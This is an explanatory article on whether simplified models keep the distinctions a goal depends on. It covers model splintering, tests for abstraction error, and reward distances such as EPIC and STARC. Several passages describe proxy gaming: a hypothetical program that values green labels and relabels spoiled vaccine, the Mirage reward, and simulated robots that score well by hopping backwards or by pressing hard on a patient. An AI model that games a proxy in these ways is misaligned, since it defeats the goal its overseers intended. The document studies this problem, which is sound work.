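Some errors can't be made this small. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* finds that even when two normally distributed measurements are almost identical, knowing one of them leaves at least about half a bit of uncertainty about the best latent that fully explains what they share. A goal such as "below 8 degrees" can have a smaller error because it doesn't have to explain everything the measurements share.

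Small differences in prediction cause more trouble. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, and both satisfy the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, so a limit on that divergence doesn't limit how far their latents differ. Bob's latent would contain nothing that a goal about the message could refer to. A comment beneath the post proposes comparing models by the policies they lead to, which is closer to what someone with a goal needs to know.

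The guarantee also holds only for one distribution of observations, which an agent's actions can change. The two thermometers agree while the store runs normally, but the manager can hold an ice cube against one of them. The readings then disagree, so "the store is cold" is no longer redundant, and a translation that relied on both readings may fail.

### When a goal's features come apart

De Blanc ends by proposing instead that programmers use a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and let the agent generalise to the rest. But several generalisations may fit those utilities equally well. Stuart Armstrong describes a related problem that he calls *model splintering*, in which features that always occurred together in the old model no longer do so in the new one. Pärnpuu describes an earlier version of the idea, from 2016, in which Armstrong considers a program that behaves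 well in training but badly in a more general environment, because it has learned to respond to regularities that no longer hold. Armstrong treats this as an ontological crisis.

Suppose that in the manager's records, every batch that stayed cold was intact and had a green indicator label, and every batch that got warm was spoiled and had a red one. The goal a program learned from these records might be cold air, intact vaccine or green labels. Then a vaccine arrives that tolerates heat but can be damaged by freezing. The table gives the chance that each option satisfies each version of the goal.

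| Option | Cold air | Intact vaccine | Green label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the generator | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Leave the vaccine in warm air | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Leave it there and attach a new label | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The records aren't enough to determine which version is right. A cautious program could run the generator, which is never more than 0.05 below the best option, whereas the other two could fall 0.95 below it. This rule works only if the three versions share a scale. When every option does badly under some version, the rule offers little protection, and the program would do better to ask the manager.

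Pärnpuu reports Armstrong's ranking of ontological crises, which gives a reason to ask early which distinctions a goal needs. A completely scrambled goal is dangerous if the program can still act on it, but people may notice the change. Armstrong considers a very noisy version of the old goal worse, because the change is harder to detect. A program that values green labels would have chosen correctly for every batch in the manager's records, and its mistake would become visible only once it could attach labels itself.

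## Testing whether a model keeps a goal's distinctions

Few models are small enough to check the conditions above state by state, so model-builders usually have to test those conditions on samples. Most of these tests compare the coarse model with an existing, more detailed one. Work on causal abstraction mostly does this too. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) observe that an expert usually proposes the simpler model and then checks whether the detailed system implements it.

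### Looking for two values in one cell

The simplest test needs the map from detailed states to cells and the goal's utility for each detailed state. For a short list of states, one pass is enough to find the lowest and highest utility in each cell and report any cell where they differ. If the store manager's model omits the condition of the vaccine, the test finds states 1 and 9, which share a cell but have utilities of 1 and 0. Such a pair proves that the model can't rank all lotteries correctly, though it may still rank the available options correctly if they never change the odds between the two states.

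When there are too many states to list, the tester can draw random pairs from the same cell and compare their utilities. If 300 pairs show no difference, then with 95% confidence no more than about 1% of pairs differ. But random draws can miss a rare state that matters a great deal. It is often better to change one feature of a state that the model omits and see whether the utility changes. If every combination of the omitted features is possible, a chain of single changes connects any two states in a cell, so testing all single changes will find any difference.

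A pass shows only that each cell has a definite utility. The cells "intact" and "spoiled" pass, but they are too coarse to predict which batches will spoil, so a tester who needs predictions should also check the conditions for a bisimulation. The search can't find a distinction that the detailed model lacks, such as the vaccine's strength before the laboratory test.

A model can also keep distinctions the goal doesn't need. If a program learns its own representation from camera images, testers can add distractors, details that don't affect the reward, such as a new wall colour or a video playing in the background, and check whether the representation or the program's choices change. Under a bisimulation metric, two stores that differ only in a distractor are at distance zero. But a program that gives every image the same representation also passes this test, so testers still have to search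 for differences that matter.

### Judgements that depend on the partition

People have to supply the utilities and probabilities for these tests, and their answers can depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this *partition dependence*. In five studies published in 2005, they found that people's probabilities tended towards an equal share for each listed category. The effect was weaker for topics people knew well, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

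Suppose the manager believes that the vaccine is intact with probability 0.8, but gives answers halfway between this belief and an equal split among the options listed. If the form lists "intact" and "spoiled", the manager puts the chance of spoilage at 0.35. If it lists "intact", "spoiled by heat" and "spoiled by frost", the total chance of spoilage rises to about 0.43. Insurance that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the vaccine is spoiled therefore looks worth buying with the longer form but not with the shorter one. A tester who saw only the manager's choices might conclude that the goal distinguishes heat damage from frost damage, which it doesn't. Repeating the question with several partitions of the same states can expose this mistake.

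### Counting reversed pairs of policies

Another test is to compute the value of each policy in a set under both models and count the pairs that the models rank in opposite orders. Suppose the manager's model omits the vaccine's condition and rewards each step of cold air instead. Policies that ignore wall colour can depend only on the air and the door. The choice of action matters only when the door is open, so there are four policies to compare. The table gives their values when all sixteen starting states are equally likely and γ = 0.9.

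| When the door is open | Value under the goal | Value in the coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| Always close it | 2.75 | 9.50 |
| Close it only if the air is cold | 2.75 | 7.25 |
| Close it only if the air is warm | 1.74 | 9.28 |
| Never close it | 1.74 | 5.00 |

The goal ranks each of the first two policies above each of the last two, giving four ranked pairs. The coarse model reverses one pair by ranking closing the door in warm air, when the vaccine is already lost, above closing it in cold air, but its top-ranked policy is still correct.

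If the tester has to estimate the values from trial runs, a small gap between them may be due to chance. The refrigerator keeps vaccine intact with probability 0.90 and the freezer with probability 0.95, so the tester needs about 220 runs of each for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

A low count is weak evidence about policies outside the sample. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a reward function called Mirage, built for a task in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a target. Mirage matches the true reward almost everywhere, but gives a higher reward near a distant spot than at the target. Agents that move at random rarely reach that spot, so comparing the two rewards on their behavior would show almost no difference. Agents trained on Mirage averaged a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2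 for agents trained on the true reward.

Planning favors states that a model overvalues, so the sample should include the policies chosen by planning with the coarse model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the reward. Of 67 policies for walking or crawling, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. A robot could score about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, both authors of the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed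 the task (0.83).

Testing only the best policy is not enough either. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a program that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The program correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the worst of the three.

### EPIC and STARC

It can take a long time to train and evaluate policies, so Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance, EPIC, that compares two reward functions directly. The first step removes potential shaping by replacing *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) with

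*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where *A*, *S* and *S*′ are a random action and two random states. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving *s*, it lowers the average reward for leaving *s* equally, and the subtraction cancels the two. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for perfect opposition. EPIC therefore treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

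*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also ignore how a reward is divided among an action's possible results, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment. In the earlier example, a door is equally likely to let in cold or warm air. Under STARC, a reward of 1 for cold air and 0 for warm is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for either, but under EPIC it is not. EPIC's stricter standard is useful if the environment may change. If the door started letting in cold air 90% of the time, the first reward would average 0.9 and the second would still average 0.5.

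One STARC distance replaces each reward with the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the average choice of a reference policy. Suppose that policy chooses between "close" and "wait" at random. For the vaccine goal, the advantages are zero except when the vaccine is intact, the air is cold and the door is open. In those states, closing has an advantage of 4.05 and waiting −4.05. For the cold-air reward, the advantages are 0.82 and −0.82 in all eight states with an open door. If we scale each set of advantages to length 1, the distance between them is exactly 1. A distance of 0 would mean that the two rewards rank policies the same way, and 2 that they rank them in the opposite order. The distance is large even though "always close" is best under both rewards, because it also reflects how differently they rank the other policies.

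Both distances give an upper limit on *regret*, the true value lost by moving to a policy that the other reward prefers. EPIC's limit applies only to the best policy for each reward and can be very loose. In the sixteen-state store, if the sample gives every conceivable transition equal weight, the limit exceeds any possible loss unless the distance is below about 0.0002. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances limit regret for every pair of policies, and that a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies has substantial regret.

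To see how well the distances predict regret, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD (a variant that uses the transition probabilities) and 0.856 for a STARC distance. Measuring size by sums of absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance was about 0.90 for two rewards whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for two whose true distance is 2. The estimates put the rewards in the expected order but were too inaccurate to confirm that a distance was zero.

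EPIC distance also depends on which transitions are sampled. In the maze task, two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward produced good policies, and two at 0.57 and 0.78 produced bad ones. Another reward, Mirage, had a distance of only 0.017 when the sample came from random movement. Adding an expert's movements raised that distance to 0.40.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that good coverage is often impossible. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, and the rewards for the rest may be undefined. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's first step to reduce the resulting errors. In their experiments, SRRD worked better than earlier distances for identifying rewards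 that came from the same agent. They also object that STARC requires computing a policy's values, which can take about as long as training a policy.

EPIC's limit on regret assumes that training finds the best policy for each reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out that a robot rewarded only for completing a task has the right incentive but may complete the task too rarely to learn much. A reward with a larger EPIC distance may then train a better policy if it gives the robot useful hints. EPIC is therefore better suited to checking what a reward favours than to predicting the result of a short training run.

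### Comparing the error with the gap

A tester who can measure how far the coarse model's predictions are from the detailed model's can use the gap conditions given earlier to check whether the error is small enough to leave a ranking intact. The check requires the gap between the options and a limit on the error in each option's value. The result depends on which error the tester measures. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, distinguish four kinds, each of which compares two ways of computing the same prediction.

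| Measure | One route | The other route |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Act in the detailed model, then coarsen the result | Coarsen the act, then carry it out in the coarse model |
| Interventional information loss | Act in the detailed model | Coarsen the act, carry it out in the coarse model, then refine the result |
| Superresolution information loss | Act in the coarse model | Refine the act, carry it out in the detailed model, then coarsen the result |
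| Superresolution consistency | Act in the coarse model, then refine the result | Refine the act, then carry it out in the detailed model |

Refining a coarse result here means dividing its probability equally among the detailed states it covers. Zennaro and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions, and report the largest mismatch over the chosen interventions. Of the four measures, interventional information loss is never smaller than any of the others, and superresolution information loss is never larger than any of the others.

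Interventional consistency is the usual measure, but a model with a single state always has zero error on it, because every result maps to that state. In one of Zennaro and colleagues' examples, a two-variable model of smoking and health has an error of about 0.385, so a tester who relied on this measure would prefer the single-state model.

The choice between the refrigerator and the freezer shows the same weakness. A model that merges full-strength and weakened vaccine gives the right chance of intact vaccine for both options, so its consistency error is zero, but it ranks the options wrongly. The information loss, using base-2 logarithms, is about 0.26 for the refrigerator and 0.08 for the freezer. An option's expected utility can differ between the two routes by at most 1.18 times its information loss times the range of utilities, which is 1.1 here. The limits for the two options add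 up to about 0.44. Refining the coarse results gives expected utilities of 0.765 and 0.8075. The gap of 0.0425 is smaller than 0.44, so the ranking fails the test, as it should.

In a simulation, Zennaro and colleagues chose a coarse model of smoking and health by minimising either interventional consistency error or information loss. They then used the model's output to predict car accidents.

| | Non-smokers | Smokers | Difference |
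|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 0.679 | 0.766 | 0.087 |
| Lowest consistency error | 0.256 | 0.341 | 0.085 |
| Lowest information loss | 0.427 | 0.680 | 0.253 |

They conclude that minimising information loss works better for this task because it gives predictions closer to the detailed model's. But someone deciding whether to smoke needs the difference between the two options, and the other model gets that almost exactly right. Even a large error doesn't affect the choice if it shifts every option by the same amount.

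The result also depends on which interventions are tested. A coarse model with ten variables has 57,002 ways to choose one set of variables to intervene on and a separate set to observe. In another simulation, on how environment affects lung cancer, testing fewer interventions gave a better match for the question of interest than testing every causal intervention. When testing for a particular goal, a tester can start with the available options and the variables the utility depends on, though a pass then covers only those options.

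The error can also change with conditions outside the model. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) estimate the error from samples. They then look for the abstraction with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions of outside factors within a chosen distance of the observed one. On images of coloured digits with added noise, this reduced the error from about 22,200 to 215, or to 48 with the distance that worked best in the test. On battery manufacturing data, the error fell from 320 to 297 or 268, with standard deviations of about 140 or more. In linear simulations without added noise, the ordinary method did slightly better.

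Felekis and colleagues also prove how large the distance must be to include the true distribution with high probability. With six variables, halving this distance takes about 64 times as much data. Their error is an average over interventions, so it can be small even when the error for one option is large. A tester who wants to protect a ranking should therefore also compute the error separately for each option.

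### Refining only where a counterexample demands it

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* builds a partition by testing it. It needs a detailed model, a question about the goal and a coarse partition to start from:

1. Find the best and worst answers that the coarse model allows.
2. If they agree closely enough to settle the question, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the history behind the worst answer and check whether it can happen in the detailed model. If it can, the problem is real.
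4. If it can't, find the cell that made it look possible, split that cell and return to step 1.

Suppose the manager wants to know whether closing the door can keep the vaccine intact from state 3 (intact, cold, open, white), and starts with the cells "intact" and "spoiled". In this coarse model, the vaccine can spoil at the next step because some intact states have warm air. In the detailed model, closing the door in state 3 leads to state 1, where the vaccine is intact. The manager therefore splits "intact" by air temperature. Closing the door now always leads from "intact, cold" back to the same cell, so it can keep the vaccine intact. This model needs three cells, one fewer than the coarsest bisimulation.

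The method doesn't simplify the model much if it keeps splitting cells until the partition is almost as fine as the detailed model. If it stops early, we can use the partition only for the question that guided the splitting. For example, we can't compute the value of waiting in state 3 from these three cells, because that value depends on where the door is.

### Deriving a partition from a stated property

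In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) also keep only the distinctions that a particular question needs, but they don't use counterexamples. Their example is an electric taxi that has to carry a passenger across a three-by-three grid without running out of battery. The state records the taxi's two coordinates, its battery level from 0 to 5 and the passenger's status. Each move uses battery, whether it succeeds (with probability 0.9) or leaves the taxi stuck in traffic. This small model has 93 states, while a 100-by-100 grid has about ten million.

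The property here is the lowest possible chance of an empty battery. To derive a partition from it, Schmidt and colleagues take four steps:

1. Solve the full model to find the best achievable chance from every state.
2. Select the states whose chance lies above or below a threshold.
3. Find the smallest combinations of facts about the state that guarantee it is in the selected set. They call these *causes*. One cause in the taxi example is a battery level of at least 1 with both coordinates at least 2, which places the taxi at the charging station.
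4. Put states in the same cell if they satisfy the same causes.

None of the causes include the passenger's status, so the partition doesn't separate states that differ only in that status. A planner could use this partition to keep the battery charged but not to deliver anyone.

A more detailed version repeats the steps for successive groups of states, each defined by its states' chance of reaching the previous group. Schmidt and colleagues compare both versions with the common practice of dropping whole variables. That practice left the model unchanged on 38% of their benchmarks because every variable mattered somewhere.

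They also compare three ways to turn a partition into a coarse model. Averaging the transition probabilities in each cell is quick but gives no guarantee. In one small example, the best chance of reaching the target is 0.6, but merging two states changes it to 0.5 and merging three changes it to 1. The alternatives are to keep a range for each probability, or to treat the model as a game in which an opponent chooses which of the merged states the agent is in. Both give a best and a worst value, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that the true value lies between them. The game usually put these two values closer together.

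The simple partition kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. The more detailed partition was usually larger but performed better, giving a narrow range of values on 10 benchmarks and a good policy on 5. A narrow range may not bring a good policy, partly because the study scores policies relative to the best and worst possible ones. If those two policies succeed with probabilities 0.95 and 0.90, even a range of 0.05 is too wide to distinguish them.

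The method is slow because it has to solve the full model before simplifying it. Some searches for causes were still unfinished after 12 hours. Schmidt and colleagues therefore tried using causes from a small model to simplify larger versions of the same problem. The partitions again kept less than 20% of the states, and some of the resulting policies were nearly optimal, but others were as bad as possible. A manager who reuses a partition this way still has to test the policies it produces.

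### Goals known only through choices

When nobody can state the goal, a tester has only someone's choices to work from. If the manager's model describes two crates identically, but the manager regularly pays to exchange the first for the second, the manager must be using a distinction that the model lacks. Showing that two crates are equally good is harder, because an indifferent manager still has to pick one. The tester can add a bonus worth 0.01 to one crate and then to the other. If the manager takes whichever crate has the bonus, the crates' values differ by at most 0.01.

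A person's choices also don't show how they would rank options they were never offered. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses STARC distances to study rewards inferred from behaviour. If two rewards explain the same choices but are far apart, they must rank some pair of policies differently, and asking about that pair is more useful than observing the same choices again. For example, a manager who always closes an open door might value intact vaccine or cold air. The tester could ask the manager to choose between closing it only when the air is cold and closing it only when the air is warm. A manager who values the vaccine should prefer the first policy, and one who values cold air should prefer the second.
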